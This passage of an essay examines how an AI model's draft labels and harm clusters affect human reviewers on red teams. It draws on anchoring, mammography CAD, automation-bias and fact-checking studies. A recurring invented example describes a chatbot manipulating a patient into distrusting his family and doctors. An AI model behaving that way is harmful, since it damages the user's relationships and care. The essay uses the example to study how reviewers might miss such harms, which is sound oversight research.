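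In another experiment, Schuman and Scott asked about the most important national or world events or changes of the previous 50 years. About 1% of people volunteered the invention of the computer, but about 30% chose it from a list. Perhaps most people hadn't thought of an invention as the kind of thing the question was about. The list may have reminded the 30% of something they did consider important, so it would be odd to call them mistaken. A model's list of harms can likewise lead a reviewer to consider one they might otherwise never have thought of.

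Survey respondents also have little reason to work hard. They answer within seconds and may take the options as a hint about what kind of answer the interviewer wants. A reviewer has more time and, ideally, more interest in the result, but she could take a similar hint from a model's category names. If they are all topics, such as "medical advice" and "financial advice", she may not think to add a category for a way of treating the user.

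### Cancers that the software didn't mark

Neither body of evidence tests people who are searching through material with an automated aid. Studies of computer-aided detection (CAD) come closer. The software marks possible abnormalities on a medical image, and a trained reader decides whether to "recall" the patient for further tests.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied what happens when the software misses a cancer. An earlier British trial with 50 readers had found that CAD made no significant difference to how many cancers they recalled, but the software had missed only about 16 of the cancers in that trial. Alberdi and colleagues assembled a harder set of 60 cases. Thirty had cancer, and of these the software had marked only ten correctly, marked the wrong place on eleven,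 and left nine unmarked.

Twenty readers judged the cases with the software's output, and 19 others judged the same cases without it. The table shows how often they recalled the women with cancer.

| What the software had done | Readers with its output | Readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 21% | 46% |

Alberdi and colleagues asked six experienced readers to look at the cancers again, this time knowing where each one was, and identified six cancers that were probably undetectable on the images. Readers recalled 33% of the remaining unmarked cancers with the software's output and 54% without it.

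The missing marks may not account for the whole 21-point gap. The researchers did not assign readers to the groups at random, because they planned the comparison only after seeing the first group's poor results. The first group's recall rate was also nine points lower for cancers that the software had marked correctly. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but it could mean that these readers were less inclined to recall anyone. If their rate would have been nine points lower for every kind of cancer, about 12 points of the gap would remain. The first group had twice as many radiologists as the second (12 against 6), so a lack of qualifications is an unlikely explanation. The estimate for unmarked cancers also rests on only five cases after excluding the undetectable ones.

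The readers knew the software from the earlier trial, where it had performed much better, and nobody told them that it would now miss two thirds of the cancers. Many didn't notice the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the earlier trial because fewer seemed distracting. A reviewer could likewise find a short, tidy list of harms useful and not notice what it omits.

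The absence of marks seems to have reassured readers about healthy women too. In the earlier trial, readers who had been unsure about a healthy woman when reading without CAD tended to move towards "no recall" when they saw the same case with it. That is a benefit, and it may be reasonable to relax a little when a usually sensitive aid finds nothing. Relaxing becomes a problem when the aid has a blind spot that the reader doesn't know about.

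### Trials in which assisted readers found more

The older British trial found no average benefit. A later analysis of the same data, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*, found that this average combined gains and losses, depending on how sensitive the reader was and how difficult the case was.

More recent software has produced clear overall gains. MASAI, a Swedish trial led by Kristina Lång, randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram for risk, sent most of them to one radiologist instead of two, and marked suspicious areas on the riskier ones. In the control group, two radiologists read the mammograms without AI. According to results published in 2025, screening found 338 cancers among about 53,000 women in the AI group and 262 in a control group of almost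 the same size.

Detecting more cancers at screening doesn't rule out missing others. A better check is to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. In the 2026 MASAI results, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. So the AI-supported procedure did not miss more cancers, and it may have missed slightly fewer.

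*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on about 460,000 women in routine screening in Germany. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. The radiologists could choose when to use AI, so women were not randomly assigned to the two groups, although the researchers adjusted for known differences.

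These totals don't contradict Alberdi and colleagues. Readers can find more cancers overall while missing more of the ones that the software leaves unmarked. Suppose a correct mark raises the chance of detecting a cancer by 5 points, and the absence of a mark lowers it by 12. If *s* is the share of cancers that the software marks, the average change in detection is:

change = 5s − 12(1 − s)

Detection improves by 3.3 points if the aid marks 90% of cancers, but falls by 1.8 points if it marks only 60%. The 5-point gain on marked cancers is invented, and the 12-point loss on unmarked ones is a rough estimate from one small study. Still, the calculation shows how a better aid can be worth having even if readers respond to the cancers it misses exactly as they did in 2004.

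This is only partly reassuring for a red team. Its model could increase the number of correctly labelled transcripts while making an unlisted harm less likely to be noticed. The loss would barely change an average over all transcripts, because the unlisted harm may appear in only a few of them.

### From cancers and car faults to harm clusters

Students, mechanics and survey respondents could all give answers that weren't on the list, but did so far less than the comparison groups' answers implied they should. A nearly empty "Other" category is therefore weak evidence that a list of harms is complete. However, "Other" was a common tag in the crowdworker exercise that Ganguli and colleagues describe, where reviewers read each transcript without a model's draft. The option may work better when people start from the material than when they already see a suggested answer on screen.

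Mammography and cluster review both involve searching real material, but mammography is easier in one respect because the reader already knows what a cancer looks like. The reviewer of the medical cluster has to notice that the chatbot is turning a patient against his family, then recognise that this is a kind of harm and that it needs its own name.

She does have more chances to notice the manipulation, because it appears in nine transcripts, whereas each cancer in the experiment belonged to one woman. If she read all nine and had an independent one-in-three chance of noticing it each time, she would notice it at least once 97% of the time. But her chances are probably not independent. If she has no concept of this harm, or is satisfied with the name "medical advice", she may pass over all nine for the same reason. She may also read only a few of them.

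The main difference from cancer screening is that a biopsy can show whether a woman has cancer, but no test can settle whether "turning users against family and doctors" deserves its own category. One team might reasonably file it under emotional manipulation, and another might separate it because it needs a different fix. But it is largely a question of fact whether the chatbot behaved this way in the nine transcripts and whether the reviewer noticed. A team can therefore measure omission errors by asking reviewers to describe what happened in a transcript and checking whether they mention the behaviour, without first agreeing on what to call it.

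## Why do reviewers follow the draft?

Reviewers probably follow the draft for several reasons at once. The proposed explanations range from laziness to good sense. Some mainly explain accepted errors and others missed categories. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) notes that psychologists don't fully understand why anchoring occurs even in the numerical experiments that gave it its name. The emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues counts against some explanations but doesn't separate the two most practical ones, trust in the model and saving effort.

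### Stopping at the first plausible answer

In a later version of Tversky and Kahneman's idea, people adjust from the anchor until they reach an answer that seems plausible. Since many answers seem plausible, they stop close to where they started.

If anchoring occurs because people adjust too little from the anchor, those who care more about accuracy should adjust further, but paying Tversky and Kahneman's participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect. *Are adjustments insufficient?* (Epley and Gilovich, 2004) suggests this is because people adjust from values they produced themselves and know to be wrong, but not from uncertain values that someone else supplies. *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (Simmons and colleagues, 2010) argues that people do adjust from supplied values, but in directions that make the adjustment hard to detect. For example, if some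 people adjust up and others down, the average barely changes. The dispute continues, and *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in a single direction from an anchor.

Harm labels have no order, so much of this argument doesn't apply to them, but the stopping rule does. A reviewer who asks only whether a suggested label is plausible will accept "medical advice" for the manipulated patient, though she would reject "data forgery". This fits the results of Sekwenz and colleagues, whose participants seldom accepted irrelevant legal provisions but often accepted closely related ones. The stopping rule can't explain why reviewers miss a category the draft leaves out, because they have no suggested label to judge.

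### Looking for what fits the label

Another explanation involves memory. *Explaining the enigmatic anchoring effect* (Strack and Mussweiler, 1997) proposes that considering an anchor brings related knowledge to mind, which people then use for their own answer. *Hypothesis-Consistent Testing and Semantic Priming in the Anchoring Paradigm* (Mussweiler and Strack, 1999) adds that people test an anchor by looking for evidence that it is right. Strack and Mussweiler call this explanation selective accessibility.

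In *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, Bahník and Strack asked some participants to compare New York's average annual temperature with 102 °F. These participants then gave higher estimates for winter than people who had made no comparison, but their estimates for summer were not higher. Presumably 102 °F made them think of hot days, which anyone estimating a summer temperature would think of anyway. A simple pull towards the number should have raised both estimates.

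A reviewer checking the label "medical advice" would look for symptoms and drugs, find them, and confirm the label. The patient's complaint about his sister is in the same transcript, but it isn't relevant to the question she is asking. She can therefore read carefully and still make a commission error. Selective accessibility may also contribute to missed categories, since she can't label a pattern she doesn't notice.

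This explanation suggests that reviewers could counter the draft's influence by thinking of reasons it might be wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that experts who listed arguments against an anchor were less influenced by it.

### Saving effort and watching less closely

Accepting a draft usually takes one click, while checking it takes thought. Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012) described this problem in survey research, where one person often checks the code another has given to an answer. They proposed that checkers take shortcuts, including trying to minimise mental effort.

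Drafts can save reviewers a lot of work. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators judged which emotions applied to short texts. When the researchers removed the model's labels, the annotators took about 50% longer and their agreement fell only slightly, so the researchers put the labels back. But saving effort can't be the whole explanation. Schroeder and colleagues found that crowdworkers took longer with suggestions than without them and still leaned heavily towards the suggested labels.

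*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of earlier experiments, reports that when several tasks compete for attention, people monitor an automated aid less closely and attend to the tasks they must do by hand. It links this to both commission and omission errors. If the model usually finds the important harms, a reviewer with a deadline may take the lack of further suggestions as a sign that there are no other harms, much as mammogram readers seem to have done with unmarked images.

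### Categories that crowd out other categories

In 1968, the psychologist Norman Slamecka gave people half the words from a list they had studied, as hints for recalling the rest. They remembered fewer of the remaining words than people who got no hints. Psychologists call this part-list cueing.

An experiment Henry Roediger published in 1978 is closer to reviewing a list of harms. People who saw the names of half the categories they had studied remembered more items from those categories and fewer from the others. One explanation is that seeing an item strengthens it in memory, so it keeps coming to mind in place of the others. The effect also occurs when people recall general knowledge.

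A reviewer who reads the model's 12 cluster names and then tries to think of a thirteenth harm may have the same difficulty. But cueing can only block a harm she already knows about. If she has never thought of turning a patient against his family as a kind of harm, the model's list isn't why she misses it. She also has the transcripts in front of her, whereas Slamecka's participants relied on memory.

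### Deferring to a more accurate source

Following the draft may simply be sensible. Research on advice, such as Yaniv's, treats other people's opinions as useful information.

Suppose an item has two possible labels, the model is right 90% of the time, the reviewer is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the model is:

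0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.79

A reviewer should accept a draft that contradicts her own reading if the draft is more likely to be right. But if the model is right only 30% of the time on an unfamiliar kind of harm, the chance that such a draft is right falls to 16%. A reviewer who knows only the model's overall accuracy will still defer to it there, and she will usually be wrong.

A reviewer may also assume that a capable model would have listed any important harm. This is a weaker explanation for missed categories, because Russo and Kolzow found that the credibility of a fault tree didn't explain why people underestimated its missing branches.

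The explanations differ in the errors they cover and the remedies they suggest.

| Explanation | Accepted errors | Missed categories | Remedy it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at a plausible answer | Yes, especially near misses | No | Compare the draft with similar labels |
| Selective accessibility | Yes | Partly | List reasons against the draft |
| Saving effort | Yes | Yes | Make accepting as much work as rejecting |
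| Reduced attention | Yes | Yes | Remove competing tasks |
| Part-list cueing | No | Yes | List harms before seeing the model's list |
| Deference | Yes | Partly | Tell reviewers where the model is weak |

### A test with 2,784 people

The emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues is the largest test of several of these explanations. Each of 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States checked ten figures from company reports. Each figure appeared with the words "according to the AI", but the researchers had prepared the drafts themselves to control the errors. They scored only the last seven drafts, four of which were wrong.

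The study randomly varied three things. For half the participants the first three drafts were all correct, and for the other half they were all wrong. Some participants who rejected a draft had to type the correct figure, while others only had to mark it as wrong. Half were told that the most accurate 10% would receive a bonus of £0.75. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation.

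The first three drafts didn't meaningfully change how people handled the last seven. This is evidence against a lasting first impression, but both groups went on to see four more wrong drafts, which may have made their opinions of the AI more similar. Participants who hadn't noticed the early errors also had no reason to trust the AI less.

The bonus didn't improve accuracy either. Since only one participant in ten could win it, it was worth 7.5 pence on average, on top of £1.95 for the task. That is a weak incentive, so the result doesn't show that reviewers with a real stake in the outcome would behave the same way.

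People with more favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors. Beck's doctoral thesis, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), gives coefficients from an earlier version of the analysis. For the regression's baseline group, they imply undercorrection of about 32% among people with below-median attitudes and 39% among the rest. Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, but in the thesis version, time spent on the task and some differences between ethnic groups had larger coefficients. The link with attitudes is a correlation, so other differences between these people could also explain it.

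### Why fewer corrections didn't reduce accuracy

Participants who had to type the correct figure rejected fewer drafts. In the abstract of the version published in 2026, Beck and colleagues stress that these participants accepted wrong suggestions more often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the experiment as evidence that people correct fewer errors when correcting takes extra effort. Yet participants who had to type corrections handled 68% of the drafts correctly, while the others handled 66% correctly.

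Both results can be true because a person who rejects fewer drafts also rejects fewer right ones. With three right drafts and four wrong ones:

accuracy = [3 × (1 − overcorrection) + 4 × (1 − undercorrection)] / 7

The coefficients in Beck's thesis show roughly how this worked. For the baseline group, requiring a correction reduced overcorrection from about 37% to 32% and raised undercorrection from about 32% to 34%. More precisely, the changes are 5.4 and 2.3 points, so accuracy rises by (3 × 5.4 − 4 × 2.3) / 7, or 1 point. Only the fall in overcorrection was statistically significant. In the published regression, which accounts for differences between participants, accuracy didn't change significantly.

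So the requirement made people less willing to object, and many of the objections it prevented were mistaken. People may have wanted to save effort, or having to type a figure may have made them test their suspicions. Someone who feels that a draft is wrong but can't find a better figure in the table has some reason to reconsider.

A single table may have contributed much of the change. The draft for BlackBerry was correct, but seeing why required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and 79% of participants rejected it. If it was one of the three correct drafts counted in the overcorrection rate, as seems likely, it alone added 26 points. Some people who doubted the figure may have accepted it when they realised they would have to supply another. This is a guess, because the published results don't give the effect of the requirement for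 each table.

For a red team, wrongly accepting a suggested label can be more serious than wrongly rejecting one, even when overall accuracy is the same. If a reviewer wrongly rejects the label "medical advice", a colleague may waste a minute on a second look, but if she wrongly accepts it, probably nobody will look at the transcript again. A team that wants to find new harms could reasonably prefer reviewers who reject too many labels.

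### Errors that people couldn't recognise

Participants caught most misprints and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but they missed most errors that required understanding the task's rules to catch. Someone who accepts drafts without looking would miss every kind of error at the same rate, so most participants must have been checking.

The BlackBerry result supports the same conclusion. Nearly four in five participants overruled the AI's figure, which they would have accepted if they had automatically deferred to the AI. They seem to have trusted their own incorrect reading of the table. Beck and colleagues also cite research by Salimzadeh and colleagues (2023), in which people disagreed with an AI's recommendations more often when tasks were complex or uncertain.

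Reviewers may have accepted many of the errors because they didn't understand the rules, rather than because the drafts influenced them. The experiment can't settle this because it had no unassisted group. For a red team, some apparent anchoring may be a training problem. A reviewer who has never learned how manipulation differs from medical advice will mislabel the nine transcripts whatever the model suggests.

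### Time pressure, expertise and explanations

Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found that people anchor more on an AI's output when they have less time to decide. The emissions experiment set no deadline, but in the thesis version, undercorrection for the baseline group was still about 32% among the fastest quarter of participants, compared with 19% to 21% among the other three quarters. The slowest did no better than those in the middle. This suggests that a minority rushed, while most of the others took enough time and missed errors for other reasons. It also explains why Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between time and accuracy.

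Deference and reduced attention lead to different predictions about expertise. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time should usually overrule a model that is right 90% of the time, so sensible deference should fade as skill grows. Reduced attention could affect anyone. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found automation bias in both beginners and experts, and concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent it. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) makes a similar argument about scientists who use AI to improve grant proposals. But tutors in *AI Knows Best?* resisted wrong suggestions better than crowdworkers in most conditions, so expertise seems to offer some protection.

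Expertise in AI may even be a disadvantage. Beck and colleagues suggest that AI researchers, who tend to view AI favourably, might miss more errors when they review a model's output. Nobody has tested this on red teams, but the practitioners in the interview study had all trained in computer science.

Fluent explanations can also mislead. Spitzer and colleagues (2024), cited by Beck and colleagues, found that misleading explanations reduced people's performance even when the AI's suggestion was right. *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop*, a newsletter article, mentions two experiments in which explanations did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it. Selective accessibility would account for this, because an explanation gives the reviewer evidence for the draft before she has looked for any against it. She may also defer to the model because a well-written explanation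 makes it seem competent.

### Trust or saved effort?

The results suggest that blind copying is not the main explanation, because people reject drafts that are obviously wrong. The results fit better with reviewers checking only whether a draft is plausible. Reviewers may stop there because they trust the model or because looking further is tiresome.

These motives are hard to separate because both affect the same decision. Let *w* be how likely the reviewer thinks it is that the draft is wrong, *d* the chance that a closer look would reveal the error, *v* the value to her of finding it, and *c* the cost of looking. A closer look is worthwhile if:

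w × d × v > c

If a reviewer thinks that 5% of drafts are wrong and that a closer look reveals half of the errors, she would expect to check 40 drafts closely to find one error. If she thinks 20% are wrong, she would expect to check only ten. Reviewers click "accept" both when they trust the model, which lowers *w* (the share of drafts they think are wrong), and when they are tired, which raises *c* (the effort of a closer look).

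Beck and colleagues tried to change *w* with the first three drafts and *v* with the bonus, but neither had a clear effect. Requiring a corrected figure made rejecting a draft more work, and people rejected fewer. This is the best experimental evidence that people follow drafts to save effort, though they may also have rejected fewer because they tested their suspicions. The survey result suggests that *w* matters, because people who like AI presumably expect fewer errors. But they may also find checking less interesting, or be less suspicious in general.

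For a clearer test, researchers could tell some reviewers that 95% of the drafts are right and others that only 60% are, while giving everyone the same drafts. Half of each group would also have to give a reason for every label, including those they accept. If the stated accuracy changed how often reviewers caught errors and the extra work didn't, deference would be the better explanation. The opposite result would suggest that reviewers follow the draft to save effort.

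Even that test would concern only drafts that exist. The emissions experiment couldn't test part-list cueing, because its participants never had to think of anything missing from a list. It was also a poor test of reduced attention. Parasuraman and Manzey associate reduced attention with competing tasks, but Beck's participants had only one task, and more than half of the scored drafts were wrong. A red-team reviewer with hundreds of mostly correct labels to check and other work waiting has more reason to stop paying attention.

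## When does a model's help make the labels better?

A model's help is most likely to improve labels when the model is more accurate than the reviewer on the items she is checking. When it is less accurate, she may do better if it gives her evidence rather than a verdict. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested both situations in fact-checking experiments.

### Models compared with annotators

The first argument for showing annotators a model's suggestions is that models have become good at labelling. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models, three doctoral students and 165 crowdworkers apply the same definitions to texts from 14 political science studies. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. In the seven studies where the students agreed most, their average agreement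 with each other was 0.61, and agreement between the students and each model except the oldest ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, the students' agreement with each other was 0.28, and their agreement with the same models ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. The crowdworkers agreed with the students less than these models did.

The students were the paper's authors and hadn't trained together on the definitions, so a trained team would probably have agreed more. Agreement also doesn't show that the labels are accurate. Still, many of the experiments on anchoring used crowdworkers, and some of them might have improved their labels by copying a recent model.

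*HUME* (2025) reports a smaller gap between models and people. GPT-5 was right on 78.9% of classification items and people on 79.1%, and people did better than any of the models across all the tasks compared. The comparison left out clustering because the researchers had trouble getting models to assign texts to clusters. Neither study therefore tested deciding which categories should exist.

People also overlook labels that apply, as the annotators in *WhoSaidIt* often did, and a suggestion can remind them.

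### Sending only the uncertain items to people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from real answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. Three trained raters had judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority verdict served as the answer key.

The researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check the sentences. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict. This confidence roughly matched how often the AI was right.

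The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual crowdworkers were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the crowdworkers' majority vote. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's answers for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy. That is about 30 more correct answers than the AI gave alone, and people had to rate only 15% of the sentences.

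Content moderation teams divide work in a similar way. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes automating easy cases and giving people those involving cultural context or unclear intent. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful election posts, mentions systems that prompt a model to rate its confidence and send items with low ratings to annotators.

Disagreement between models can also identify difficult items. Nakamura and colleagues scored this disagreement from 0, when all 13 models agreed, to 0.5, when they split evenly. In the studies where the students agreed most, the average score was 0.075 for texts the students labeled unanimously and 0.250 for texts they disagreed on.

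### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was uncertain about. They divided crowdworkers into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without the AI, and the other nine saw different parts of its output. The table shows how often individual raters in three of the groups were right about the 280 uncertain sentences.

| What raters saw | AI was right | AI was wrong | All 280 |
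|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is a calculation from the other figures.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters most when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they did much worse than people working alone. The researchers call this overreliance, and it also occurred when raters saw only the verdict and a confidence score. With the verdict alone, the drop was not statistically significant. Both the instructions and the screen warned raters that the AI could be wrong, but this didn't prevent overreliance.

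Showing annotators only the AI's evidence helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. The AI may have found useful web pages even when it drew the wrong conclusion from them.

Another group saw two AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. These raters didn't over-rely on the AI, but they also did no better than unaided raters when the AI was right. Their overall accuracy was 64.9%. This result seems less encouraging than the experiment on reporting illegal posts, where opposing arguments protected people with little downside. But the fact-checking raters had twice as much text to read as any other group, and may have ignored much of it. The AI also hadn't been trained to argue both sides.

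### Where copying helps and where it hurts

The copying model explains why the same help can have opposite effects. Suppose raters copy 41% of the AI's verdicts, as people seem to have done in several of the labelling experiments. For the whole set of sentences:

final accuracy = 0.41 × 0.877 + 0.59 × 0.751 = 0.803

For the 280 uncertain ones:

final accuracy = 0.41 × 0.605 + 0.59 × 0.673 = 0.645

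So copying would raise accuracy by about 5 points on the whole set and lower it by nearly 3 on the uncertain sentences.

Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict did better than this on the uncertain sentences, at 69.8%, so they can't have been copying at random. To produce the results in the table, they would have had to copy about half of the right verdicts but only a quarter of the wrong ones. This selectivity was enough to offset the AI's lower accuracy, but their advantage over unaided raters was small enough to be due to chance.

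A red team should therefore check its model's accuracy on the transcripts that reviewers will see. If the model labels the easy ones automatically, reviewers get the transcripts on which its draft labels are worst. Its average accuracy across all transcripts would then be a poor reason to show reviewers the drafts.

### When raters improve

Jain and colleagues later repeated some of the experiments with the same pool of crowdworkers, who by then had more practice. Individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the whole set, and was 74.1% on the uncertain sentences. Showing evidence no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences, and showing everything, including the verdict and confidence score, reduced accuracy to 70.0%. The copying model predicts this reduction, because copying an AI that is right 60.5% of the time lowers accuracy more as the rater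 gets better.

Practice may also account for much of the apparent benefit of showing people evidence. The study's best overall accuracy was 91.3%, when people saw the evidence for the uncertain sentences and the AI handled the rest, compared with 89.3% when people had no help. But the 91.3% came from a later run, which was open to people who had taken part before. In the final round, practised raters achieved 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence.

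The researchers also chose the 62% confidence threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the combined figures are probably slightly too high. Sending uncertain items to people is still better supported than showing them evidence, because the benefit appeared with both new and practised raters.

In one test, a large bonus for accuracy didn't prevent overreliance. Raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right, a far larger reward than in the emissions experiment. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse than unaided raters offered the same bonus. However, average accuracy was around 70%, so some raters may have thought they couldn't earn the bonus.

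Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, and people might no longer do better than the model on sentences where its labels are uncertain. A team that uses this method has to keep checking that its reviewers outperform the model on the items they review.

### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

A person labeling with a model's help usually doesn't do better than the better of the two would alone, though this depends on which of them is better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

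The combination of person and AI beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). The copying model can't produce the first result, because its final accuracy always falls between the person's and the AI's. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

Experiments that used the same design for different tasks had different results. In classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. To reach 90%, people must have accepted the AI's answer mostly when their own was wrong. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%.

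The combination also did worse than the better of the two when people chose from a set of options (g = −0.27). When people created open-ended content, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19), though it could be due to chance. Choosing a harm label from a list is the first kind of task. Naming a cluster is more like the second, but the result doesn't show whether people would notice a category the AI had left out.

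An update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI and draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work.

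Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, which fits the results of sending only uncertain items to people. This finding was exploratory, so other features of those experiments might explain it.

The update also found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations. Both results are consistent with the overreliance in the fact-checking experiments, because explanations can raise average accuracy while making people more likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

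These averages are not enough reason for a red team to let its model work alone. The experiments measured performance on tasks that the AI could also attempt alone, but a red team needs people partly to recognise harms that its model doesn't distinguish.

### Does a draft save time?

Studies report conflicting results on speed. *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest time saving from drafts, in an experiment where annotators chose one of 14 propaganda techniques for each tweet.

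| Experiment | Seconds per item without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Sahitaj and colleagues, propaganda | 151.7 | 41.1 |
| *AnnoABSA*, restaurant reviews | 34.8 | 24.2 |
| Schroeder and colleagues, New York conversations | 54.3 | 66.2–91.1 |
| Schroeder and colleagues, Boston conversations | 72.2 | 84.4 |

Elsewhere, Belcavello and colleagues found only a small saving, and every kind of help in the fact-checking experiments made raters slower.

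*AnnoABSA* reports the most convincing time saving. Eight experienced annotators worked with and without suggestions on separate days, and the researchers varied which came first. But the researchers measured only speed, so the annotators may have saved some of that time by checking less.

The propaganda result is harder to interpret because Sahitaj and colleagues used different tweets in the second round and replaced their most experienced annotator. The other annotators had also already practised in the first round. Agreement between annotators also rose, from an alpha of 0.12 to 0.59.

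To keep the annotators independent, the researchers hid the model's overall label for each tweet and showed only the phrases it had picked out, each with its own label. But in tweets with three or more such phrases, the first phrase's label matched the hidden overall label 77% of the time, so the annotators could often have worked out the model's answer. Their majority labels agreed closely with the hidden ones (kappa 0.84). The rise in agreement therefore doesn't show that the labels improved.

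The most plausible explanation for the conflict is that a draft saves time when producing an answer takes longer than checking one. The restaurant-review annotators had to mark phrases and fill in up to four fields for each opinion, so a good draft saved them many clicks. The annotators of the New York and Boston conversations only ticked boxes, and the suggestions gave them more to read and an extra question about quality to answer.

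A reviewer of red-team transcripts spends most of her time reading and only a few seconds choosing a label. A draft label can't save her much time unless she reads less, which makes her more likely to miss something. Cluster names save far more time because she can read five transcripts instead of 40, but she runs the same risk of missing something.

A model's draft labels can make the work feel easier even when they don't make it faster. In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025), nine annotators labelled the moral themes of social media posts about vaccination, and all of them said that a model's labels and explanations greatly reduced their mental effort. That helps a person with hundreds of transcripts to read, but it doesn't show that her labels are better.

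### Sparing reviewers disturbing text

A model can also reduce how much harmful material people have to read. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews research linking content moderation to burnout, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. The researchers tested a tool that hides the name of the group a comment attacks and uses a language model to soften offensive expressions. In the full version, moderators can click to see the original words.

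Eighty participants moderated comments on a fictional news site using different versions of the tool or no tool. Those who used it were no less tired or upset afterwards than the control group, though in interviews they described it as a buffer against the hatred in the comments. Accuracy was between 75% and 80% in every group, and people who saw softened text caught slightly more of the hate speech. One short session may not show what the tool would do for someone who reads such comments every day.

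But participants also rated softened comments as less severe, so a red team that softens its transcripts might underestimate how serious some harms are. Summaries could leave out even more. In the invented example, the harm to the manipulated patient lies in how the chatbot talks about his family and doctors. A model that doesn't detect this might summarise the conversation as "a patient discusses his illness". That summary would remove the evidence the reviewer needs without sparing her anything distressing.

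Sending only uncertain items to people reduces exposure more directly. If the company sent its reviewer the same share of transcripts as in the fact-checking experiment, she would read about 90 of the 600.

### Confidence in an incomplete list

Whether those 90 would include the nine transcripts about the manipulated patient depends on what the model's confidence measures. Each sentence in the fact-checking experiment was either accurate or inaccurate, so one of the available labels was always right. But a list of harms may lack the right category, and when it does, confidence measures only how consistently the model chooses among the listed ones. Even a well-calibrated score can't identify a category that isn't on the list.

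The model might label the nine transcripts "medical advice" on almost every run, so its confidence would be high and none of them would reach the reviewer. If the company had instead sent her 90 transcripts at random, she would have had about a 77% chance of receiving at least one of the nine.

The model's confidence could also help her. If it was split between "medical advice" and another label, all nine might reach her. Disagreement between several models might also identify them, unless all the models gave the same wrong label.

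Older models often chose a wrong answer when the right one was missing. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) replaced the right answers to multiple-choice questions with "None of the above". All the models except GPT-4o and its smaller version chose that option at most 48.5% of the time. *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) describes a similar test for classification, in which researchers remove the correct label and see whether the model answers "none-of-them".

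Current models may do much better, and a red team can run the same test on its own model. It could delete "privacy" from the list and see whether the model labels privacy transcripts "Other" or confidently gives them another label. This is probably easier than handling a new kind of harm, because the model's training data already describes privacy violations as harmful.

### Fewer errors that are harder to notice

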